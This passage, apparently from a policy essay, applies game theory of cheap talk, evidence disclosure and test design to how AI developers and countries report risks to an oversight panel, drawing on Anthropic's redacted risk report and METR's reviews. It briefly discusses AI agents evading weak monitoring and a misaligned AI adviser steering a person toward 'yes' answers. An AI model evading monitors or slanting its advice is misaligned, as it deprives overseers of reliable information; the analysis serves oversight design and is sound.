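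Limits on the range of responses matter because they make some pairs of reports contradictory. Ambrus and Takahashi use a budget as their example. If the panel has 100 inspector-days to divide between cyber, biology and everything else, and B reports that cyber needs 70 days while A reports that biology needs 50, at least one of them is wrong, and the panel can't tell which. This problem doesn't arise when the two risks have separate scales and separate stakes, because any cyber level can go with any biological level. It returns with the weighted question, because B could report a total that is impossible given A's answer.

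If both countries want lighter safeguards on both risks, the panel can respond to any contradiction between their reports as if both risks were at their maximum. This deters both countries from lying, but an honest mistake brings the same response. Ambrus and Takahashi also consider the case where small disagreements may lead only to small changes in the response. Exact reporting is then impossible if one country wants lighter safeguards on both risks and the other wants heavier ones on at least one, even if both biases are tiny.

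Correlation between risks causes a different problem. A model that is good at one kind of technical work is often good at another, so the panel can learn something about cyber risk from evidence about biological risk. This does no harm if B's cyber report is exact, because A's biological report then adds nothing to the cyber finding. Levy and Razin, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, point out that Battaglini's result depends on both senders knowing exactly the same information. If B's report is only an estimate, the panel will also use A's biological report to improve its cyber finding. Suppose each 0.1 change in the biological report moves the cyber response by 0.03, and the panel takes A's report at face value. If A wants the cyber response 0.2 lighter, it does best by understating biological risk by about 0.06. If it wants the response 0.4 lighter, it understates by 0.11, so the size of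 its stake matters here too. In *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2007), Levy and Razin show more generally that this effect of one question on another limits what an expert can convey.

Noise isn't always so damaging. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, look for schemes in which every combination of messages makes sense, so that the reader never has to punish a mismatch. In a small version for a single risk, the scale has nine equal bands, labelled from the bottom 11, 22, 33, 12, 23, 31, 13, 21 and 32. One reporter gives the first digit and the other gives the second. If the level is 0.5, the honest code is 23. A first reporter who lies can only turn this into 13 or 33, which moves the response to 0.72 or 0.28. A reporter with a bias of 0.04 wants a much smaller change, so it tells the truth. Together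 the two convey nine levels, although either alone could convey only four.

The scheme works best when the reporters have a small chance of being completely wrong and otherwise know the exact level. If each instead has a slightly inaccurate estimate, a reporter near the edge of a band can't be sure which digit the other will send, and honest reporting can break down from the edge inward. Ambrus and Lu avoid this with a mediator or a second round of messages. The reporters must also answer separately. If the second hears the first digit before choosing its own, two developers with the same bias can together lead the panel to a neighbouring band.

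Blocs are a problem for the two-country scheme too. A and B could agree that each will understate the other's sensitive risk by 0.1, which would reduce each country's loss from 0.04 to 0.02. But once B has understated cyber risk, A can cut its loss to 0.01 by reporting biology truthfully. Battaglini proves that, with squared losses, no such agreement is an equilibrium. That is reassuring for a single assessment with private reports, but less so for allies who deal with each other every year. Publishing each country's report would make it easier for them to check that the other had kept the agreement.

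The most serious difficulty in comparing reports on AI is that reporters know different things. The two-country result requires A and B to know both levels, but a country often knows only about its own systems, in which it has a stake. If nobody outside A can examine A's systems, the panel has no other report to compare with A's, and ten other countries' reports on their own systems won't help. Comparison works for questions that several parties can investigate for themselves, such as how much a released model helps a novice with laboratory work.

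The laboratory evidence is also less encouraging than the theory. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested a setting with several senders and several dimensions in which theory allows full revelation. Full revelation occurred in particular settings, but senders usually conveyed only part of their information and tended to exaggerate. If students in an experiment don't find the honest equilibrium by themselves, governments may not either, and a panel would probably have to explain whose report it will use for which question.

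### One message, several audiences

The analysis so far has assumed that each report has a single reader, but a published safety report is also read by regulators, rivals and investors, who will react to it in different ways. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analysed cheap talk with two audiences in 1989 and found, in Levy and Razin's summary, that a second receiver may make communication easier.

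For example, a developer knows whether its new system is powerful or weak. The table lists what the developer gains or loses if an audience believes the system is powerful instead of weak.

| Audience | Developer with a powerful system | Developer with a weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | +5 | +2 |
| Regulators | −3 | −3 |
| Both at once | +2 | −1 |

Neither audience learns anything from private messages, because every developer tells investors that its system is powerful and tells regulators that it is weak. In public, the developer has to give both audiences the same message. A developer with a powerful system then gains 2 by admitting it, because the extra investment outweighs the extra regulation, and a developer with a weak system loses 1 by pretending it is powerful, so both tell the truth. Regulators should therefore pay attention to what the company tells its shareholders,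 and give little weight to a private assurance that the system is less impressive than the public announcement suggests.

A second audience can also prevent honest communication. For example, a company may be reporting to a regulator on whether its safeguards have a flaw. A company with a flaw gains 2 if the regulator knows, because the regulator will help to fix it, while a company with sound safeguards loses 1 if the regulator wrongly thinks they are flawed. If only the regulator hears the report, both kinds of company tell the truth. If investors and customers also hear it, a company that admits a flaw loses 4 from their reaction, for a net loss of 2, so every company reports that its safeguards are sound.

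Whether public or private reports are more informative depends on the subject. Public claims should be more credible about capability, where investors and regulators give the company opposite incentives, than about safeguards, where everyone rewards good news. Companies could reveal more about safeguards in confidential reports to a regulator that helps more than it punishes. New York's confidential summaries of internal-use risk have this advantage only if companies expect them to stay confidential, because a company that expects a leak will write its private report as if it were public.

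### Whose evidence to seek on which question

When many parties can study a risk, a panel should choose its sources by what they stand to gain or lose as well as by their expertise. The best source on the cyber risk of a released model may be a country or company that can test the model and has no commercial stake in it. The panel also needs to know the direction of each source's likely bias. This makes a leading country a poor basis for a cross-check, since it may want either to hide its lead or to advertise it.

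If the panel can't separate the questions, it should look for sources with opposed interests in the same question and let each reply to the other. Otherwise it should collect each report before the reporter has seen the others. A second company with the same interests is mainly useful for evidence that the first doesn't have.

For a system that exists only inside a company, there may be no second source, but the panel can still ask the company to compare risks. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) shows that an expert who knows about several issues can often credibly rank them, even if it would not be credible about any one alone. In an example computed by Levy and Razin, an adviser wants the response to one risk to be 0.4 too strong and the response to another 0.3 too strong. Both biases are above the 0.25 limit, so the adviser could convey nothing about either risk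 on its own. But it can credibly say whether the first risk is well above the second. If it says yes, the reader responds with about 0.75 to the first and 0.25 to the second, and if it says no, with 0.40 and 0.60. The adviser can't exaggerate both risks at once, because raising one response lowers the other.

A panel could therefore ask a developer which capability of its unreleased system worries it most, or which of several unreleased systems most needs outside testing. The answer would help the panel decide where to send its few inspectors, though it wouldn't reveal how dangerous any capability or system is. Even this approach may fail when the stakes are very high. Levy and Razin show that, as the conflict of interest grows, informative equilibria of this kind exist only in special cases, such as when the two risks are exactly symmetric.

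## Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

A developer whose word the panel doesn't trust may still be able to share the logs of a dangerous-capability test, rerun the test in front of inspectors, or give them the model for a week. Models of verifiable disclosure assume that the developer can withhold such evidence but not forge it. Real records fit this assumption less well, partly because the developer usually chose the test. When the assumption does hold, readers can learn everything the developer knows, even without a rule requiring disclosure.

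### Why silence unravels

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the unraveling result for a seller who wants a buyer to think highly of a product. According to Wu's summary in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (2022), the seller has to disclose everything, because a rational buyer would otherwise assume the worst.

A developer can take the seller's place, with authentic evaluation results that establish the true level θ exactly. The reader knows that the results exist, thinks every level from 0 to 1 equally likely, and sets safeguards equal to the level it expects. The developer wants the lightest safeguards possible, and showing the results affects it only through the safeguards the reader sets.

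Suppose that no developer shows its results at first, so the reader expects 0.5 from each of them. Every developer below 0.5 can then do better by showing its results. Once they have all done so, the silent developers are the ones between 0.5 and 1, and the reader raises its response to silence to 0.75. A developer at 0.6, which benefited from silence when the response was 0.5, now does better by showing its results too. Once every developer below 0.75 has done so, the response to silence rises to 0.875, and so on.

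If every developer below some cut-off c discloses, the silent ones average (1 + c)/2. That is higher than c unless c is 1, so some developers just above the cut-off always want to disclose as well. The process ends only when everyone has disclosed except the developer at 1, which gets a response of 1 either way. The rounds need not actually happen, because a developer that expects a sceptical reader can work out the end point and publish straight away.

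Unlike in cheap talk, the size of the developer's bias makes no difference here. A developer with a bias of 0.12 wants a response of θ − 0.12, so it prefers silence only if the response to silence lies between θ − 0.24 and θ. The developers that stay silent are therefore all at least as dangerous as the reader assumes. The reader raises its estimate accordingly, and the unraveling proceeds as before. The same happens with a bias of 0.5, which would reduce cheap talk to babbling.

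The same logic applies to claims that are true but vague. If a developer can prove either its exact level or only that the level is "below 0.7", a sceptical reader should treat "below 0.7" as 0.7, because a developer at 0.5 would have proved "below 0.5".

Evidence is often coarse. In one of Wu's examples, a job applicant has a degree that proves skill but doesn't show whether the skill is in finance or accounting. The firm would reject an applicant who only talks or only shows the degree, but one who shows the degree and names a department can get an offer. A reproducible score in an AI company's safety report can likewise establish a broad range, which limits how far the surrounding prose can mislead.

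Wu proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium when the reporter can prove any true statement and always prefers a response in one direction, and the reader gains less from each further increase in the response. AI assessments can easily break these conditions. Suppose a panel asks leading countries for results on their best systems, scored from 0 to 1. Half of the countries want to look weak and half want to look strong, but the panel doesn't know which are which. Countries that want to look weak hold back high results, and the others hold back low ones. Half of all countries stay silent, and their results average 0.5, so the panel has no reason to think worse of them.

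Developers may also disclose nothing when the reader faces a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the reader can only halt development or let it continue, and halts it when the expected level is 0.7 or higher. If every developer is silent, the reader expects 0.5 and lets them all continue, so no developer gains by showing anything. The reader can prevent this by announcing that it will halt any project that doesn't show a result below 0.7. Developers below 0.7 then disclose and the rest don't, so the reader is right to halt the silent ones. Putting the burden of proof on developers can therefore change which projects are halted, even if the threshold stays the same.

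### When the reader can't tell whether evidence exists

Unraveling also assumes that the reader knows the developer has results. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985. If some developers have never run the test, a developer with bad results can stay silent and pass for one of them.

Let p be the chance that a developer has results. The silent group then contains the developers without results, who average 0.5, and the developers with results above the cut-off c, who average (1 + c)/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between showing c and staying silent, so the reader's response to silence must equal c:

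$$c=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2}+p(1-c)\cdot\frac{1+c}{2}}{(1-p)+p(1-c)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-p}}{p}$$

With p = 0.5, developers whose results show a risk below the cut-off of 0.586 disclose them, and the rest say nothing and are assigned a risk of 0.586. With p = 0.9, the cut-off rises to 0.76.

| Chance that results exist | Cut-off | Share of developers with results who hide them | Share of silent developers who are hiding something |
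|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.586 | 41% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.667 | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.760 | 24% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.909 | 9% | 90% |

Even when 99% of developers have results, the 9% of them with the worst results still hide them. These are the results a panel on AI risk most needs. Hiding also casts suspicion on developers who have no results. Their average risk level is 0.5, but when 90% of developers have results (p = 0.9), the reader treats those without any as if they were at 0.76.

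Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) make a similar distinction in *Verification Required*. Withholding evidence is informative if the evidence is reliable and takes few resources to provide, but silence is ambiguous if verification takes many resources or is only sometimes possible.

A panel could reduce the ambiguity by finding out who has tested what, even without seeing the results. It may be easier to learn that a government's testing institute examined a model than to learn what it found. Silence from a country with such an institute should worry the panel more than silence from a country without one. Tracking tests is harder for models that exist only inside a company, since the panel may not know about them. Penalties for concealment would also raise the cut-off, but only if someone can later establish that the evidence existed.

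### When showing evidence has a price

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia found another reason for silence, which applies even when everyone knows that the evidence exists. Showing it may cost something.

Return to the developer whose results certainly exist, and suppose that showing them costs it as much as an extra 0.2 of safeguards would. If the developers above c stay silent, the reader responds to silence with (1 + c)/2. The developer at the cut-off pays c + 0.2 if it shows its results, so

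$$c+0.2=\frac{1+c}{2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=0.6$$

Everyone above 0.6 stays silent and gets a response of 0.8. The cut-off is 0.9 if the cost is 0.05, and nobody discloses if the cost is 0.5 or more.

Developers as a group would rather not have the option to disclose. The reader's average response to them is 0.5 whether or not they disclose, because the reader is right on average. When showing evidence lowers a developer's payoff by 0.2, six in ten still show it to avoid being grouped with more dangerous developers, which lowers the average payoff across all developers by 0.12. An industry might well agree to publish little, and its safest members would be the ones tempted to break the agreement.

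Publishing evidence harms AI developers mainly by exposing secrets, since a detailed account of a model's performance can reveal to competitors which training methods worked. This harm probably differs a lot between developers, and outsiders can't easily measure it. Suppose half of all developers have secrets they would never reveal, the other half could publish without any loss, and the reader can't tell them apart. The cut-off is then 0.586 again, because a developer with results it can't show looks exactly like a developer with none. Developers that could publish can therefore withhold their results by falsely claiming confidentiality.

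### Transparency and security

Disclosing evidence to a rival can weaken a state militarily. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this risk to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to judge whether the rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later war.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their argument to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. A monitor checking a declaration might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training workload. The answers could reveal how fast the other state can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national-security work. The same cluster of chips may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence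 agency. Daley contrasts this with missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance, and with biotechnology, where a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or weapons.

Daley's proposed remedy is to separate the compliance signal from the secret. The monitoring channel should carry the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run stayed under the threshold, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge protocols can help. They let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing why, and under stated assumptions they limit how much the exchange reveals. Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that such methods would work across a whole regime against a hostile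 state.

These methods lower the cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model, though they leave several other problems unsolved. If that cost falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the share of developers that stay silent falls from 40% to 10%.

Minimal disclosure doesn't help the reader find evidence that nobody has declared. A proof that the declared run stayed under the limit doesn't rule out a larger run at an undeclared data centre, so Dye's problem remains. Minimal disclosure also can't control what a rival infers by combining the answers with satellite images, hiring records and power consumption. Daley points out that a series of harmless-looking reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival can store the data and analyse it later with better AI systems.

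Capability reports have a more basic limit. A state can say whether a training run stayed under a threshold without revealing much else, but it can't say how capable its best model is without telling rivals what they want to know. No filter can remove that secret and still pass on the answer. A panel can reduce what the state reveals by asking whether a capability exceeds some level instead of asking for the score, but its finding is then coarser.

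Better monitoring technology may not help either. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a state needs 40% access to its rival's facilities to be confident of compliance, and the rival will tolerate up to 50%, so they can make a deal. If both sides then get better analytical tools, the monitor needs only 30%, but the rival will tolerate only 20% because each piece of data reveals more, and they can no longer agree. Daley argues that the problem reinforces itself because fear of leaks leads a state to restrict access, the restriction leaves doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access than before.

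Deciding how much doubt to accept is a political judgement. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a test ban, and Washington asked for seven, but seismologists didn't choose either number. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Daley concedes that the weakness of his scheme is its assumption that both states want limited mutual warning. A state that expects a lasting advantage from secrecy would lose too much by disclosing, and no protocol could reduce that loss enough to change its decision.

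### Readers who are too lenient toward silence

Unraveling depends on readers being suspicious when evidence is withheld. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether they are in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show the number or leave the report blank, but could not report a false number. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

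If the receiver is fully sceptical, senders should show every number from 1 to 5 except perhaps 1. If all senders left their reports blank, the average number behind a blank report would be 3, so senders with 4 or 5 would show theirs. The average would then fall to 2, so senders with 3 would show theirs. That would leave only 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so senders with 2 would show theirs too.

Senders in the experiment showed favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones. This was sensible, since their stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of blank reports unless they got repeated feedback about their guesses.

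Some developers stay silent even when the reader of AI reports is only slightly lenient. Suppose the reader moves only halfway from the overall average of 0.5 to the true average of the silent developers. The cut-off is then 0.667, and the third of developers with levels above it stay silent. Their levels average 0.833, but the reader responds with 0.667. If the reader moves nine-tenths of the way, one developer in eleven still stays silent.

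Governments have staff whose job is to be suspicious and who follow the same few companies for years, so they may do better than the receivers in laboratory experiments. But they rarely get the feedback that improved those receivers' judgment. A test result that a company withholds may never come to light, or may emerge years after the decision it would have changed.

A receiver can notice an omission and still misinterpret it. Mahmud and colleagues had five language models play senders and receivers in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales, where some claims were checkable and the receiver could make only a few checks. In one illustrative exchange, a sender reports a laboratory test but leaves out the patient's risk factors. The screening agent notices the gap and is pessimistic about it, but draws the wrong conclusion and views the claim too favourably. The models that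 were good senders were often weak receivers, which is a bad sign for a panel that plans to have AI systems read company submissions.

### What Anthropic showed METR

Anthropic publishes its risk reports in redacted form and has let the evaluation group METR read the internal version, which gives a rare chance to compare public and private evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low.

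In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

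As the disclosure models predict, the hidden evidence was worse than the visible evidence. This doesn't show that Anthropic hid the examples because they were unflattering. A detailed account of how monitoring failed could help a person or an AI agent evade it. Unfavorable evidence is often also dangerous to publish, so a company that redacts purely for security will still leave the public with too favorable a picture. To take invented numbers, suppose that monitoring caught 14 of 20 bad actions. The company publishes ten cases, nine of them catches, and withholds the other ten, which include five misses, because they would help an attacker. Readers of the public version see a 90% success rate, while reviewers with full access see 70%.

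Companies sometimes volunteer bad news, as Anthropic did in other parts of its report. The headings in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026), include an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. thezvi's favourable judgement of the report nevertheless depends on presuming that the company hasn't silently left out the worst, and a reader who has seen only the public version can't check this.

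The terms of the October review also left a gap, because Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor wording changes and improved some of its methodology, but it kept all its conclusions. Under such terms, however, a reader who sees no review of some other report can't tell whether nobody wrote one or the company blocked it, which is Dye's problem applied to whole reviews.

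METR had a better arrangement for a larger study, published on 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the hidden material. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but they depended on redacted material, including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how it split its computing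 power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

Disclosing the redactions removes the ambiguity Dye described, because readers know that the evidence exists. The company still faces the harm from disclosure that Verrecchia described. Anthropic described the redactions as protecting information that could accelerate other AI developers, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The harm here isn't limited to the company. If the details would help rivals go faster, a reader worried about the pace of AI might also prefer that they stay hidden.

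The two versions of the August report show how a true statement can mislead. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described AI as significantly speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

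A reader familiar with Milgrom's work would have inferred without help that "not yet 2" probably means nearly 2, because a company at 1.3 would have said "less than 1.5". This inference assumes that the company wanted to look slower than it was. The inference is weaker for a company courting investors, which might want to look faster. Even so, the distinction mattered for policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

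The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began with a note about Claude's conflict of interest. An insider with full access is well placed to find omissions, but outsiders cannot know whether Claude would have objected to one, or whether the company would have published the objection.

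A shared assessment could ask for a statement like the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. With such a statement, a panel doesn't have to guess what the redactions hide, but it does have to trust whoever read the redacted passages, and that reader's word is cheap talk from a reporter with its own interests. For example, METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

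## Choosing the test to shape the finding

A developer can publish every result in full and still influence what a panel concludes, because it usually chose the test. Bayesian persuasion is the theory of how much that choice can influence a panel that knows the developer's goal.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the idea with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially think a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and the judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report whatever he finds. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect.

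The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 60, half of them guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor wanted convictions, but convicting is still reasonable given the evidence.

### Clearing an AI model

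In an AI version of this example, the defendant is an AI model and the judge is a panel that decides whether to clear it for release. Everyone starts with the belief that there is a 60% chance the model is safe. The panel clears it only if it comes to believe that chance is at least 90%, and the developer wants clearance whether or not the model is safe. These numbers, and those in the variations below, are illustrative.

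If there are 150 such models, 90 are safe and 60 are unsafe. With no test, the panel refuses them all. With a perfect test, it clears the 90 safe ones, or 60%. The test that is best for the developer passes every safe model and one in six unsafe ones. Of the 100 models that pass, 90 are safe, which just meets the panel's 90% bar, so the panel clears all 100, or 67% of the total. If one more unsafe model passed, the safe share would fall to 89% and the panel would refuse every model that passed.

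The panel's beliefs after the test must average to its prior. The panel puts the chance of safety at 0.9 for the two-thirds of models that pass and at 0 for the one-third that fail, and 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.6, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on what a test can do to the beliefs of a reader who reasons correctly. For any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior, some test produces it.

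The panel gains nothing from the developer's test. A bar of 90% implies that clearing an unsafe model is nine times as bad as clearing a safe one is good. If clearing a safe model earns one point, the 90 safe models add 90 points and the 10 unsafe ones subtract 90, so the panel would have done as well by refusing all 150. A perfect test would have gained the panel 90 points.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this example hold much more generally. The reader is certain it is right when it does what the reporter least wants, and only just persuaded when it goes along with the reporter. So a panel can trust a failure on a developer's own test, but should expect a pass to be only just strong enough to persuade it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating, whatever its mixture of talk and evidence, gives the reporter more than this one, so 67% is the most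 the developer in the example can get.

A developer can shape the finding without aiming for one in six. It can give the model fewer attempts at each task, prompt it less skilfully or leave out some tools, and stop making the test more rigorous once the panel is satisfied.

### The graphical solution

The optimal test is easiest to find on a graph with the panel's belief that the model is safe on the horizontal axis and the developer's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.9 and 1 for beliefs of 0.9 or higher. Without a test, the belief stays at 0.6 and the developer gets 0. A test replaces that point with two or more others. If there are two, the developer's average payoff lies on the straight line between them, directly above 0.6.

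The developer wants the highest such line. Imagine a string stretched tight over the top of the graph. It rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.9, then runs flat. Its height above 0.6 is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and its two ends on that sloping stretch, 0 and 0.9, are the beliefs that the best test produces. Theorists call this method concavification. If μ₀ is the prior, v(μ) the developer's payoff when the panel's belief is μ, and pᵢ the chance that the test leads to belief μᵢ, then

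$$V(\mu_0)=\max \sum_i p_i\,v(\mu_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\,\mu_i=\mu_0$$

Graded safeguards can make a developer's unchecked reports informative, and they also encourage good testing when the first restrictions are the most burdensome. A developer gains from a test only if its average burden across the possible results is lower than its burden with no test. Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of being unsafe, and the panel sets safeguards, on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to its estimate of that chance. If the burden is the square of the safeguard level, it is 0.16 with no test and averages 0.4 with a perfect one, so the developer will choose a test that reveals nothing. If the burden is the square root of the level, so that the first restrictions add the most, it is 0.63 with no test and still averages 0.4 with a perfect one, so the developer will choose the perfect test.

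### Who sets the test, and how high the bar is

If the panel sets the test, it will choose the perfect one. Out of every 100 models, it then clears 60 instead of 67, and its gain rises from zero to 60 points. The developers lose a tenth of their clearances, all of them for unsafe models.

A panel that can't set the test can still require stronger evidence. The table shows the developer's best response per 100 models and the panel's gain, which, as before, falls by nine points for each unsafe model.

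| Bar | Models the panel clears | Unsafe models among them | Panel's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 63.2 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 60.6 | 0.6 | 55 |
| Perfect test | 60 | 0 | 60 |

With cheap talk, a stricter halt threshold could leave governments knowing less, but when the developer chooses the test, a stricter threshold leads it to choose a better one, as long as a good enough test exists. If the most rigorous test available still passes one unsafe model in twenty, a pass can raise the chance that a model is safe only to 97%. A panel that requires 99% would refuse every model, even those that pass, and the developer would have no reason to test.

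As with a halt threshold, the higher bar works only if the panel would stick to it. Keeping the developer unsure of the bar can work instead. Suppose the developer thinks the bar is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.95. A test built for 0.9 gets clearance 67% of the time if the bar is 0.9 and never if it is 0.95, or 33% on average. A test built for 0.95 gets clearance 63% of the time under either bar, so the developer chooses the stricter test.

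Lowering the bar has the opposite effect. A panel that would clear a model at 0.6 gets no test, because it would already approve the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce communication, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model it makes more communication possible.

The burden of proof also determines who has a reason to commission tests. In the example, the panel refuses by default, so a rival country that wants a refusal gets one without commissioning a test. If the panel instead clears models by default and refuses only when the chance that a model is unsafe reaches 50%, the developer has no reason to test, but the rival does. The rival's best test flags all 40 unsafe models in every 100 and 40 of the 60 safe ones, so the panel refuses 80 of every 100.

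### When several parties design tests

A tester can undo a rival's design by running a further test. Suppose the developer's test leaves the panel putting the probability that a passing model is safe at exactly 0.9, just enough to clear it. If the rival may then test the models that passed, it could choose a test that lowers this probability to 0.89 for 91% of them and raises it to 1 for the rest. The panel would clear only 9% of the models that passed the first test.

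The developer can protect itself only by leaving the rival nothing to add. The rival gains from another test whenever the panel's belief that a model is safe is at least 0.9 but below 1, and the developer gains from one whenever that belief is above 0 but below 0.9. Testing therefore stops only when the panel knows for certain which models are safe, even though both opponents want to manipulate the panel.

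Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) study such contests in general. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) summarises the work as identifying conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model lets each sender tie its evidence closely to the others', as the rival does when it tests only the models that passed. Two developers with the same interest don't help, since neither wants to change the mind of a panel that is only just willing to clear a model. And a rival can only run its further test if it has access to the model, which a foreign government will rarely get.

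Yachbes and Tardos study a single sender, a misaligned AI system that advises a person on several yes-or-no questions. The person wants as many right answers as possible, while the AI wants as many answers as possible to be "yes". If the questions are unrelated, the person does no better than by guessing from the prior alone. If they are related, the AI may have to reveal something useful, because one message has to serve for all the questions, but the person's score can rise by at most half. The largest gain in their six-question example is 26%. The finding that a test designed by the developer may be worth nothing to a panel therefore extends to panels that have to judge a system on several risks.

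### What commitment requires

All of this assumes that the developer fixes the test before anyone knows the result and can't change course afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow list situations that come close to meeting this assumption. Prosecutors in the United States must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and would volunteer evidence against the accused anyway. Major biomedical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A software company that offers a limited trial version lets customers see the results for themselves.

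An AI developer could do the equivalent by filing its evaluation plan with the panel before training ends, or by letting inspectors watch the tests. It doesn't need to promise to publish the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the developer can withhold it, provided the panel knows which test the developer ran and nobody can forge the evidence, because the panel will treat silence as a failure. A developer that quietly reruns a failed test, or shows only the best of several finished results, breaks the first condition.

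A developer that has already examined the model in private can also pick a test that it knows the model will pass. A panel should ask what the developer had tried before it chose the test.

In practice, commitment is partial. Elliot Lipnowski, Doron Ravid and Denis Shishkin (2022) analyse a sender who commissions a report but can sometimes influence what it says. In the clearance example, suppose the developer's testing team reports honestly with some probability, and management changes the report to "pass" the rest of the time. If the reports are honest 95% of the time, the developer can still get 67% of models cleared, but only with a stricter test that passes 12% of unsafe models instead of 17%. At 90%, the test can pass only 7% of them. At 83.3%, it has to catch every unsafe model, and the panel is still only just persuaded.

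Below that level, even a perfect test is not enough for clearance. If reports are honest 82% of the time, at least 18% of unsafe models get a "pass", the chance that a passing model is safe is below 0.9, and clearances drop from 67% to zero. Trust can therefore decline for a while with no visible effect, until a small further loss ends all clearances. This gives a developer close to the threshold a strong reason to have an outside laboratory run its tests.

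That collapse does not hurt the panel, because it gained nothing from the developer's test. But when the panel sets a perfect test itself, tampering reduces its gain from 60 points per 100 models to 42 if reports are honest 95% of the time, and to 24 at 90%.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested these ideas with a game that covers cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion. A sender first announces which message they will send for each possible set of facts, then learns the facts and may privately revise the plan. The receiver sees a message from either the original plan or the revised one. The probability that it comes from the original plan is known, and it measures how committed the sender is. Senders could misreport the facts under one set of rules but only conceal them under the other.

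The theory makes opposite predictions for the two sets of rules. Translated into the clearance example, they are:

| Rules | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can misreport | Panel learns nothing and clears 0% | Panel clears 67% |
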